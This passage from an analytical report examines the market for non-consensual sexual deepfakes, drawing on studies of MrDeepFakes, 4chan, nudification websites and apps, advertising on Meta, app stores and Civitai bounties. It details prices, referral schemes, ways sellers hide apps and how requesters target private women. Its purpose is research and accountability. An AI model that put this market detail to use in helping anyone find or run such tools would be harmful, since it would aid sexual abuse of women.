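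If all 830 requests had led to a sale at the average price, sales would have totaled about $73,000 over five years. That figure is a poor guide to the sellers' real income, because most negotiations moved to private messages and over 90 percent of buyers posted publicly only once. But it suggests that the visible trade in commissions was small compared with the audience. Most people who wanted celebrity deepfakes could watch them for free.

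In a sample of 263 paid requests, nearly a quarter expressed the buyer's own sexual interest in the woman. Other buyers wanted to put the woman in her place, like the one who thought a video might "humble" a woman with "a huge ego". In 7 percent of requests, the buyer presented the commission as a service to other members, who would enjoy the result too. That motive makes sense only if other people recognise the woman.

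In eight of the 263 requests in the sample, or 3 percent, the buyer stated that the target was not a celebrity. One request was for a girl the buyer "liked" and another was for the buyer's partner. Both broke the site's rules, but moderators removed neither, and verified sellers replied to both. The buyer who had asked for the partner later thanked the seller for delivering within a week from just a few photos. Because the site banned such requests and the price would put off anyone only mildly interested, the 3 percent share is a poor guide to how many people would have asked somewhere cheaper and more permissive.

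MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes, though nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure. Activity then rose on the other forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked.

### From celebrities to acquaintances

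One of those forums was 4chan's request board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro randomly sampled 1,000 opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and, from the text, classed 86.1 percent as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Cui and colleagues collected every archived thread they could from the same board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, which gave them 3,661 threads and 49,874 media files. Automatic detectors picked out the sexual images, then the ones among them that were made or altered with AI. For video, a check of 200 clips found that over 98 percent were AI-made and sexual, so the researchers counted all 8,203 that they could process, bringing the total to 24,105 images and videos. A language model then judged whether each showed a celebrity, a category that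 included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. The 55.78 percent share of private individuals mentioned earlier comes from this count. Among videos alone, the share was 60.26 percent.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a 100-image test set. If all its errors were celebrities mislabeled as non-celebrities, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as about 44 percent. The result for requests is more robust. The researchers identified 16,876 requests, of which 74.75 percent concerned non-celebrities, and the same worst case would leave that share above 60 percent.

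Their comparison with the past is shakier, because they do not explain the 4.7 percent they give for earlier studies. That figure may not measure fame at all, since it is exactly the share left after subtracting the 95.3 percent of MrDeepFakes targets who were women. The 14 percent who missed that site's fame threshold make a better baseline, although that figure counts people and the 4chan figure counts items. The definitions also differ in a way that hides some of the change, because a woman with 50,000 followers was too obscure for MrDeepFakes but counts as a celebrity in the 4chan study.

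Cui and colleagues themselves argue that earlier work overlooked private targets, for three reasons:

- Abuse of celebrities is concentrated. The ten most frequent accounted for 15.71 percent of all celebrity items, while private targets are scattered across a great many people with a few items each, so no single case stands out.
- Pictures of celebrities travel. Items showing one celebrity turned up in 38 different threads, but a fake of somebody's classmate rarely leaves the thread where it first appeared, and a researcher who samples popular sites will miss it.
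- Celebrities attract press coverage and can afford to respond. Private targets often have neither advantage and may be reluctant to come forward.

If these biases are as strong as Cui and colleagues think, some of the apparent shift isn't real, because private targets were there all along and nobody counted them. The Telegram bot's 63 percent figure is also evidence for this.

*It Takes a Forum*, a second 4chan study, seems to contradict these findings, but its method and the thread it covers may explain the difference. It labels 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for people known in real life, in a recurring thread on a different board between June and November 2025. The labels are based only on text. Requests for an actress usually name her, but a request for a coworker may consist of her photo and two words, so the study could have missed many of these. The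 thread also specialised in making images at home with LoRAs, and its guides linked to 156 of these files, covering 141 famous women. In November 2025 this community moved to the request board that Cui and colleagues sampled two months later. If it was still there, it would have lowered the share of non-celebrities in their sample.

### Who does what on the forums

People who want a sexual deepfake on these forums don't need to know how to make one, because others do that work. *It Takes a Forum* sorts 282,154 comments from the 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit groups by what each contributes. Some people ask for images or help, some make images, some teach, and many just talk. On Reddit, others promote commercial nudification tools.

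Teachers wrote only 1.3 percent of the 4chan comments. Among the few users who kept a consistent name, 71 began by chatting or asking and later posted images of their own, and 40 of them had exchanged messages with a teacher first. This pattern is consistent with recruitment, but the study does not report how many users talked to a teacher and never made anything, and people who already intended to make images are the most likely to ask for lessons.

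On Reddit, 1,543 users mentioned a commercial tool, and two-thirds of them posted a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits when someone else signs up or buys. This gives customers who can't afford more images a reason to recruit others. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a tool contained the word "consent".

Requests far outnumber the pictures posted in answer. Cui and colleagues matched faces within each thread and found an answer to 22.6 percent of requests. *It Takes a Forum* puts the rate for image requests at 0.4 percent, but it counts only direct replies, so it misses pictures posted any other way. Even by the higher figure, more than three in four people seem to have left without a picture, and they could then learn to make one, pay for one or give up.

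The makers also influence what people ask for. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five items and together produced a fifth of the total. Requests peaked whenever the most prolific of them opened a new thread. Several makers set conditions. One accepted requests only for private individuals, and others gave priority to requesters who disclosed the woman's name and their relationship to her. Some of the 74.75 percent therefore reflects what the makers would accept. But makers answered requests for celebrities slightly more often (25.2 percent against 21.7), so they can't have consistently favoured acquaintances.

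### Why one photo matters

A simple calculation shows why tools for celebrities and tools for acquaintances developed differently. Suppose that making a convincing fake of a new target costs F in time and money, that n people want to see that target, and that each will give v for it, in cash or in praise. The work pays for itself if

n × v ≥ F

The number of people who want a deepfake of a film star, n, runs to thousands. The median video on MrDeepFakes had 14,300 views, so a hobbyist could spend days making one and still feel rewarded. If the target is a former girlfriend, n may be 1, and the fixed cost of making the deepfake, F, has to fall below what that one person will pay.

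F was high for face-swapping software because each target required many pictures. Guides on MrDeepFakes recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images of the target's face, which the maker then had to sort and clean. Members freely shared existing collections, but only 8 percent of the 326 threads requesting a collection on somebody new received a download link. Members who did not gather images themselves were therefore mostly limited to targets whose images another member had already collected.

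A tool that needs only one photo removes most of that work. The developer builds it once, and each customer can use it on a different woman, even one who interests no other customer.

| Method | Pictures of the target | Who the targets were |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap video on MrDeepFakes, to 2023 | 3,000 to 15,000 | Mostly celebrities; 14 percent of those checked fell below the site's fame threshold (Han and colleagues) |
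| LoRA, from 2022 | About 20 | From celebrities to Instagram users without large followings (Hawkins and colleagues) |
| DeepNude's successor on Telegram, 2019 to 2020 | 1 | 63 percent private acquaintances, by members' own account (Nordot) |
| Video made from a still, 2026 | 1 | 60 percent non-celebrities (Cui and colleagues) |

Across these rows, the share of private targets is higher where the method needs fewer pictures. The share does not follow the order of the dates, since a one-photo tool existed in 2019, before LoRAs of real people became common. That counts against the idea that the targets changed simply because attitudes loosened over time. It fits better with two groups of users who wanted different people and chose their tools accordingly, though the four rows come from four different places, so other differences between the sites could also explain the pattern.

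The 4chan images show the same division within one board. The image model SDXL, the most common base for the LoRAs shared there, produced 36.4 percent of the celebrity images but only 18.2 percent of the others. Among the shared sexual LoRAs of specific people, 98.6 percent depicted famous women. People publish LoRAs of actresses because thousands of strangers can use them, while a LoRA of a classmate is useful to almost nobody except the person who made it.

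Video changed the most. In 2023, skilled hobbyists made sexual deepfake videos of celebrities from thousands of frames, and buyers could commission one for about $90. By 2026, software could animate a single still image, and private individuals appeared in a larger share of videos than of images.

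## Nudification websites and apps

On the forums, someone who wants a fake nude has to post the woman's photo and hope that a skilled stranger will make one. Nudification websites sell much the same picture for about 30 cents, without the buyer having to deal with anyone. DeepNude ran on the buyer's computer, where pirates could copy it. Customers use its successors through a browser or phone app, but the software runs on the seller's servers, so the seller can charge for every picture.

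### What the sites sell

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these sites in July 2024. The researchers collected names from lists kept by non-profit organisations and from articles ranking the "top" tools until they found no new ones. They went through each site as a customer would, from the landing page to deleting the account, and noted the wording, features and prices. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so their results describe what sellers advertise, not how well the software works.

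Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, evidently the source of AAP's 19-in-20 figure. Seventeen had pictures of women in various states of undress on the landing page, and the text on 14 mentioned only women or girls.

Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School studied 29 such apps for *There Are No Limits*. According to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*, Williams started with 101 candidates and dropped those that were defunct, duplicated, in Russian or mainly meant for something else. Williams also dropped any app that did not require users or subjects to be adults, so the 29 probably look more respectable than the trade as a whole. All 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The other 17 added female sex characteristics to images of men, as DeepNude had done in 2019. One app called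 its male option the "gay section", which suggests that the developers had not considered that women might be customers.

DeepNude's maker had blamed a shortage of male photos for the app working only on women, but that explanation was less convincing by 2025, when 12 of 29 sellers had managed to include men. The other 17 probably judged that too few customers would pay for the extra work, so the omission is a clue about demand, though some may just have rented a model that somebody else had trained only on women. At least some sellers do pursue smaller markets. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey of 181 sites, describes one operator with three promotional accounts on X, each for a different audience by gender or sexual orientation.

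The same imbalance appears among politicians, where the number of possible targets is known. A 2026 study found 50 Members of the European Parliament on platforms of this kind, and 46 of them were women. Women hold about two in five seats, so if the makers had picked members regardless of gender, about 20 of the 50 would have been women. A female member was roughly 17 times as likely to appear as a male one. That ratio is imprecise because only four men were found, but women were clearly targeted more often. Male politicians are photographed just as often, so the supply of photos can't explain the difference.

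Ten of Gibson and colleagues' 20 sites stated in their terms of service that the user needs the consent of the person in the photo. Seven of those ten also mentioned consent before the user made an image, but none checked that the user had it. Seven sites required the person shown to be an adult, but said so only in their terms of service. Fourteen sites asked users to confirm their own age at some point. Two years later the checks were no better. ISD could open 163 of its 181 sites from the United Kingdom, where the law has required robust age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025, and only two of the 163 had any.

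The way these sites advertise makes their consent clauses hard to take seriously. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a site that offers to let customers "see any Girl clothless with the click of a button". Another suggests that people too shy to talk to the person they love upload her photo instead. Some sites offer to collect the pictures from Instagram.

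The apps protect their customers more than the people in the photos. All but one of the 29 apps Williams studied had a privacy policy, which typically assured users that the seller would delete their images or keep them only briefly. Almost half had a procedure for removing images. Some of these procedures explicitly covered images made without the subject's consent, so those sellers know that people use their apps this way.

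Undressing is the basic service. Nine of the 20 sites in the 2024 study would also put the woman into a sexual scene, five would change her clothes, and seven would alter things such as her weight, her apparent age or the style of the picture. Customers could pay more to skip the queue (ten sites), get faster results (eight) or remove a watermark (seven). The watermark gives customers a reason to upgrade, and until they do, every picture they share advertises the site.

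At the cheapest paid level, a picture cost 31 cents on average, with prices ranging from 6 cents to $1. In their article on the study, Gibson and colleagues give an average of 64 cents and do not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the $87.50 that sellers on MrDeepFakes typically asked for a video. One of the 20 sites in the sample offers a better comparison, because it still employed human "experts" to do the work. It charged $20 a picture, about 65 times the automated price of 31 cents.

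Prices per picture have hardly moved since. In 2026 ISD found that most sites charged 10 to 50 cents, usually through credit bundles starting at $9.99. Sellers seem to compete by giving more away. In 2024, eight of the 20 sites offered a free nude, always blurred or heavily watermarked. In Williams's sample, 26 of 29 had a free trial or a free tier, and ISD says sites universally offer one to five free pictures. The three samples differ, so the trend is rough. Free pictures should appeal most to people who are just curious and would be put off by a price.

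### Sellers and what they earn

The 34 providers Graphika counted drew 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The 181 sites ISD counted drew an average of 40.1 million a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest alone drew over 9 million. Between the two counts, the number of sites grew about fivefold and the audience by two-thirds, so the average site's audience fell from around 700,000 to around 220,000. One would expect this in a market that costs little to enter. The comparison is rough because ISD probably searched harder than Graphika, both totals count a person who visits three sites three times, and the traffic figures are modelled estimates.

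The number of sites also overstates the number of sellers. ISD looked closely at 28 of the busier sites and identified at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. Running several sites lets an operator appeal to different customers and stay in business when one site goes down. Many sellers may not have their own model. Five of the 20 sites in the 2024 study sold access to their software for resale under a new name, at prices from $20 to $299. The most expensive package included a manager and a marketing plan.

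In July 2025, the researcher Lakatos reviewed 85 sites for the online publication Indicator and estimated their revenue at up to $36 million a year. Indicator believes this is the first estimate of the trade's revenue. The figure is the top of a range, and any such total depends on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much, because operators don't publish accounts.

Even the highest revenue estimate implies that few visitors buy anything. It equals $3 million a month, or 300,000 sales of the cheapest bundle at $10 each. That is fewer than one sale for every 100 of the 40.1 million monthly visitors ISD counted. The revenue and visitor figures come from different years and different sets of sites, but even if revenue had since doubled, more than 98 in 100 visitors would still leave without paying. Visitor counts therefore measure interest in these sites, which is far more common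 than spending on them.

Many sellers reward people who bring in customers. Eight of the 20 sites in the 2024 study ran affiliate schemes, in which a promoter earns a share of what each new customer spends, and the published shares ranged from 25 to 50 percent. Five gave any user two or three free pictures for bringing in someone new, and about two-thirds of Williams's apps offered similar rewards. One site in ISD's survey claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million at rates of up to 40 percent, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The claim advertises the scheme, so the true figure may be lower.

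At these rates, a seller who can hand over half the price and stay in business must spend very little on making the picture. The main expense is finding buyers, which gives sellers a strong reason to stimulate demand as well as serve it.

Nudification sites get nearly everything else they need from ordinary technology companies. Lakatos found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, 104 of 181 sites used Cloudflare. ISD stresses that nothing suggests these suppliers know what their services support.

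Payment is the main exception. Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency in 2024, five accepted nothing else, and four gave discounts of 10 to 20 percent to customers who used it. The discounts suggest that sellers find card payments costly or unreliable. ISD found that by 2026 some sites showed a familiar card checkout but passed the money through cryptocurrency companies, which makes it harder for banks to notice what they are processing. ISD could identify only 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in only one country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites had registrations in both England and Belize, and its terms of service named Estonian law.

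### How customers arrive

If sellers had created most of their own market, a large share of visits should come from advertising and promotion. ISD broke down the 161 million visits that the ten biggest sites received from December 2025 to February 2026:

| Source | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Address typed in, bookmarked or otherwise opened directly | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
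| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Social media accounted for about 5.8 million visits. The OECD's summary credited that total to YouTube and X alone, but those two supplied only 3.1 million, and the total counts visits rather than people.

At face value, more than three-quarters of visits came from people who already knew the address or went looking for it, which favours the view that demand comes first. But the categories are imprecise. Someone who sees an advertisement in January and types the address in February counts as a direct visitor, as does a customer returning for the tenth time. Links on other websites include those in articles by affiliates.

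The ten biggest sites need advertising least, but a newcomer may depend on it completely. 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* describes one such newcomer, whose operator kept buying ads through new Facebook pages after Meta removed the old ones. Advertising therefore probably affects which seller customers choose more than how many customers there are, although the site's figures don't rule out that many of its visitors had never thought of the idea before.

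Search engines help sellers of nudification tools reach customers. ISD typed simple terms into Google, Bing and Yahoo and got links to the tools on the first page of all three. Many of the links led to articles recommending particular tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. When ISD asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudification apps, all six refused. The information was equally public in both cases, so the difference was that the chatbot companies chose to withhold it.

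ISD also collected 109,972 public posts from more than 30 platforms to learn why people wanted the images. Forty-five posts named "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 named "my ex". One person asked for images of a teacher, hoping to get her fired. Another wanted to slip a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was in distress, because it would be "really really funny". ISD concludes that control and power drive this activity more fundamentally than sexual gratification does.

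That conclusion fits the people who post, but it may not fit the typical customer of a website, who pays 30 cents, shows the picture to nobody and leaves no post for researchers to find. Sellers appear to expect such customers, since many promise to delete the pictures. Public requests over-represent people who want an audience, including those who want to humiliate someone. The posts are therefore good evidence that this motive exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

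### What the advertisements promise

In 2023, Graphika found that spam links to these services on platforms including Reddit and X had risen by more than 2,000 percent since the start of the year. Promotion has since become more automated. According to ISD, Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or fake, that had promoted a single service since April 2025. ISD counted more than 7,000 posts for another tool, many of them identical. Promoters typically left such messages under photos of women in bikinis, and in one case under photos of a visibly underage girl.

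Advertisers target men and offer them sexual deepfakes of any woman they choose. The Daily Dot reported that an Instagram advertisement in April 2024 used Kim Kardashian to demonstrate the software, beside the words "Undress any girl for free". By late 2025 video had become the usual product. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports advertisements that promise to turn any photo into a pornographic one. The headline of Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (September 2026) appears to quote a similar advertisement. ISD found references to "ex-girlfriends" on the sites, and a promoter on TikTok suggested uploading a photo of "your crush".

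The same platforms also carry advertisements for AI girlfriends. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* quotes one in which a fictional woman introduces herself as "created just for you". Comparing the two products helps to separate demand for made-to-order sexual images from demand for sexual images of a particular person. A man who only wants made-to-order images can get them from an AI girlfriend app without involving a real person. If nudification tools still sell when that alternative is easily available, at least some customers must care who is in the picture.

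Indicator found advertisements for services that failed to deliver the promised nudes, which suggests that some advertisers are scammers. Their presence is a sign of strong demand, but it also means that the number of advertisements is not a reliable measure of the number of working tools.

Meta bans advertisements for nudification tools and promised a crackdown in June 2025, but Indicator counted more than 25,000 such advertisements on Meta's platforms that year. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, from September 2026, suggests a slower pace, with 11,000 in about eight months, or roughly 16,500 a year. But both counts are minimums, and the apparent fall could mean that advertisers have become harder to spot. At least 5,909 of the 2026 advertisements, more than half, were for domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Blocking those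 domains and publishers would have stopped these advertisements, at least until the advertisers came back under other names.

*Broken Promises*, a July 2026 report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, traced advertisements to GatherOne, one of Meta's official advertising agencies for the Chinese market. According to The Next Web (2026), the group linked 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne, and 43 of them had run more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that make non-consensual images of women. GatherOne then said it would stop accepting new advertisements for nudification services. Meta told Bloomberg that it had banned one of the apps and no longer allowed links to several others, and said it takes "aggressive steps" against them.

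In September the group reported 332 advertisements on Meta's platforms that contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material, some of it made from photos of real children. Many of the advertisements promoted nudification apps.

### App stores and the 5.5 billion downloads

Apple and Google forbid nudification apps in their stores. The Tech Transparency Project searched both stores three times in 2026, and its totals grew enormously:

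| Search | Apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | About 38 | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The January figures come from ISD's account. The April totals come from eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*, and the number of apps comes from Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026). The October figures come from Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026).

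The 32-fold difference in revenue over six months comes mostly from what the researchers searched for, rather than from growth. In April the terms included "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude", and about 40 percent of the top results could undress a woman. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* also found that the stores suggested similar search terms and showed advertisements for such apps.

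In October the researchers posed as a 13-year-old boy and searched for 14 terms, including "AI photo editor", "AI video generator", "face swap" and "AI try on". By then both stores blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". Because the most specific terms were blocked, the list of 135 apps came largely from general ones.

The researchers downloaded the first 15 results for each term and tested them on AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. They listed an app if it would undress the woman or put her into a sexual image or video. This is a fair test of whether an app has a working safeguard, but it does not establish that the developer intended this use or that many customers want it. The download and revenue figures also cover all of an app's uses over its lifetime. A photo editor that 100 million people downloaded to brighten their holiday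 photos would add 100 million to the total if it failed the test.

General photo and video editors are therefore almost certainly in the October totals, and they probably account for most of the money. The $3.9 billion is more than 100 times the highest annual estimate for the 85 websites. Other research suggests that ordinary apps qualify easily. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps, which developers typically market as a way to amuse friends, and could make sexual deepfakes with 109 of them. The figure of 135 is a useful minimum count of apps that lack an effective safeguard and that a 13-year-old could download, and parental controls did not change that result. The 5.5 billion downloads are a nearly meaningless measure of demand for abuse.

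The same blurring may affect a survey that Bloomberg reported in July 2026. More than half of 557 American teenagers told researchers at George Mason University that they had used nudification tools to make at least one image of themselves or others, and more than a third said they had been victims. In the three-country survey of adults, only 3.2 percent admitted to any perpetration. Teenagers may well use the tools more than adults do, but the teenage figure includes images of oneself, which are not abuse, and a teenager who had tried on a swimsuit in a photo editor might have answered yes. The survey is better evidence that teenagers know about these tools than of how many use them against classmates.

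Both stores had begun to act before the October search. In March, ISD found many apps by searching common promotional terms, but in June the same searches found none. After the Tech Transparency Project contacted Apple in October, the company explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms.

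Some app businesses already relied on hidden features. In November 2026 WIRED reported on an investigation by AI Forensics, a non-profit research organisation, into a network of apps disguised as everyday tools. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) summarises the findings in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. One app offered hairstyles and outfits to anyone who installed it from Google Play, but people who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could see a different interface with tools for making sexual images. Another app posed as a pet portrait maker.

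The researchers traced 444 app records through settings shared between the websites behind these apps, though not all of the apps were in the stores at once. On 11 September, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. Gangwar adds that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. They also found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the network's pattern, many times Indicator's count for roughly the same period. The researchers identified these partly by their wording, so the total may include ads for other things, while Indicator counted only ads it could tie to a nudification service.

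Apple said that the apps followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps loaded. It removed 19 of them, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) also reports. Google had taken down most of the related apps before WIRED asked about them. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network's domains and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

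A seller who hides the product this way gives up the customers who search the store for it, since they would find only hairstyles and pet portraits. These sellers evidently expected advertisements to bring in enough buyers without those customers.

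## Civitai: paid requests for models of real people

Visitor counts for nudification sites show how many people look at the tools, but not whom they want pictures of or what they would pay. Civitai, a website launched in November 2022 for sharing image models, has public records of both. Most of its files are LoRAs, small add-ons that can teach an existing model one person's likeness. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it.

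In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties". A user describes what they want, uploads example images and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which costs a dollar per 1,000. Other users submit entries, and the requester chooses one or more winners. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of another bounty told the reporters, "I am very afraid of what this can become."

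Bounties are unusually direct evidence of demand because each one records the target, the date, the reward and whether anybody earned it. Surveys depend on what people will admit, requests on 4chan don't include a price, and most deals on MrDeepFakes were negotiated in private. Bounties still leave out people who can train a LoRA themselves and people unwilling to ask in public. The second group probably includes most of those who want pictures of a colleague or a former partner.

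### Counting the requests

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers the 4,847 public bounties posted on Civitai between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for a LoRA and 1,475 for finished images, so most requesters wanted a tool they could reuse. By the time of collection, 84 percent of bounties had ended with an award. Cui and colleagues found answers to fewer than a quarter of requests on 4chan, though most Civitai bounties did not involve real people and the two figures are only loosely comparable.

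The researchers then sorted the bounties in three steps:

1. Civitai rates each picture from PG to XXX. The researchers classed a bounty as explicit if any of its example images had a rating of R or above, which covered 43 percent of the total.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 read the title, description and images of the other 2,752 bounties and assigned each to one of eight themes. Its instructions put requests for a real person ahead of every other theme. It flagged 315, and a human reviewer rejected 16 of them.
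3. GPT-4.1 refused to process highly explicit pictures, so for the explicit bounties it saw only titles and descriptions. It flagged 31, and the reviewer rejected seven.

That left 323 requests for real people, 299 non-explicit and 24 explicit, or about 7 percent of all bounties. In an earlier test on 150 bounties, GPT-4.1 had matched a human's labels on all 12 requests for real people. But the reviewer checked only the bounties GPT-4.1 flagged and would not have caught any it missed, so 323 is a minimum. Missed requests are most likely among the explicit bounties, where a requester could have identified the woman by her photo alone.

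### Who asked, for whom and at what price

Of the 323 requests, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. The other two involved several people or nobody in particular. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. In four cases the requester claimed to be the target or the target's spouse. One made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request, and the site gave the supposed wife no way to confirm it.

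Ghosh and colleagues do not give an average payment for requests for models of real people. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30. Together they paid about $27,300. The standard deviation was about $10 in both groups, so a few requesters must have paid far more than the average. If requests for real people paid about the same as the rest, they were worth roughly $1,800 over 15 months. All these sums are minimums, because some requesters discussed paying extra entrants outside the bounty system.

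Six dollars is about a fifteenth of what sellers on MrDeepFakes typically asked for a video, but buyers may have cared just as much. Training a LoRA is quick, so competition keeps the price down regardless of what buyers would have paid.

A fairly small group did much of the asking. The busiest 20 percent of requesters posted about 56 percent of the requests for real people, compared with 53 percent for non-explicit bounties in general and 49 percent for explicit ones. The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If user i posted xᵢ requests and there are n users, it is

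G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The top line adds up the gaps between every pair of users, counting each pair twice. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number of requests and approaches 1 if one person out of many posted them all. If four users post one request each and a fifth posts six, the fifth differs by five from each of the others, so the top line is 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. The bottom line is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, and G is 0.4. G was 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for non-explicit bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones, so requests for real people were only slightly more concentrated than the rest.

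The 56 percent figure also implies that at most about 180 people posted requests. The less active four-fifths of requesters posted the other 44 percent, or about 142 requests. Each of these people posted at least one, so there were at most 142 of them. The site had 3 million registered users, and the tastes of so few requesters may not match those of everyone else who used models of real people.

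### Why only 24 requests were explicit

Only 7 percent of the requests for models of real people were explicit, compared with 48 percent of all bounties. Taken at face value, this would mean that people who requested these models were much less interested in sexual images than other users.

The label can't support that conclusion because it depends on the example pictures, not on what the requester planned to make. Someone who wanted a sexual LoRA of an actress could upload ten red-carpet photos, and the bounty would count as non-explicit. It would still count as non-explicit if the description asked for sexual content, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to label the bounty as a request for a real person whatever else it asked for.

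Requesters also had a reason to choose harmless pictures. Civitai allowed explicit images of invented characters but banned any "mature or suggestive" depiction of real people. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule applied to what was visible on the site. A LoRA advertised with ordinary portraits complied, and anyone who downloaded it could combine it at home with a base model that makes sexual images. The 24 requests are therefore probably those whose posters didn't hide the purpose or didn't know the rule.

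The other 299 requests don't prove sexual intent either. Some people want a portrait, a film poster or a picture of themselves. Information about the models on the site gives only hints. Of those tagged "celebrity", 14.5 percent also had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had "nude" and 0.1 percent "nsfw" (not safe for work). One uploader wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the results would tend to be explicit too. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 14 were of adult performers. Nobody can see what users generate on their own computers, so the sexual share of the 323 requests could be anywhere from 7 percent to nearly all.

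Civitai put a notice on some bounties saying that only work-safe images were allowed and explaining how the person shown could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the non-explicit bounties for models of real people but only 58 percent of the explicit ones (14 of 24).

### What users made without being paid

Paid requests accounted for very few of the models of real people on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024, more than 100 for every bounty requesting a real person. Those models had 14.9 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found almost the same number using the site's own "person of interest" flag. They counted 33,804 add-on files, or 15 percent of all those on the site.

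Tips can't have been much of an incentive to make these models, since those tagged "celebrity" had earned about $1,500 in total, or roughly 4 cents each. As with the celebrity videos on MrDeepFakes, attention seems to have been enough. The models averaged 433 downloads each, and the 100 most popular averaged about 14,300 and accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model, half had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

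To find out who the targets were, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an entry only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender, then merged entries for the same person. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

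This method removes anyone the language models don't recognize, so it can't show how many private people were targeted on the site. Hawkins and colleagues found at least one target with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and 1,165 models with an Instagram tag. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a later study of harmful image models, found 16 that targeted particular social media creators and that their makers said were trained on the creators' own posts. One maker listed the targeted woman's accounts on OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit as sources.

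The share of women differs between requests, models and downloads:

| What the researchers counted | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties for real people (Ghosh and colleagues) | 289 of 323 (89.5%) | 31 (9.6%) |
| Models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face (Hawkins and colleagues) | 2,008 of 2,083 (96.4%) | 74 (3.6%) |
| Downloads of the Civitai models in that sample (Hawkins and colleagues) | 98.4% | 1.6% |

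The middle row covers 2,083 models that the researchers sampled from the full 34,439 and labelled by hand. They left out models with few downloads, which may have excluded some models of men.

The gap between 90 and 96 percent is too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean requesters were less focused on women than makers were. People have little reason to pay for something they can download for free. Models of famous women were plentiful, so someone who wanted a model of a man was more likely to have to request one, just as buyers on MrDeepFakes offered more for male targets. Bounties therefore reflect demand that free models had not met, and downloads are a better measure of what most users wanted.

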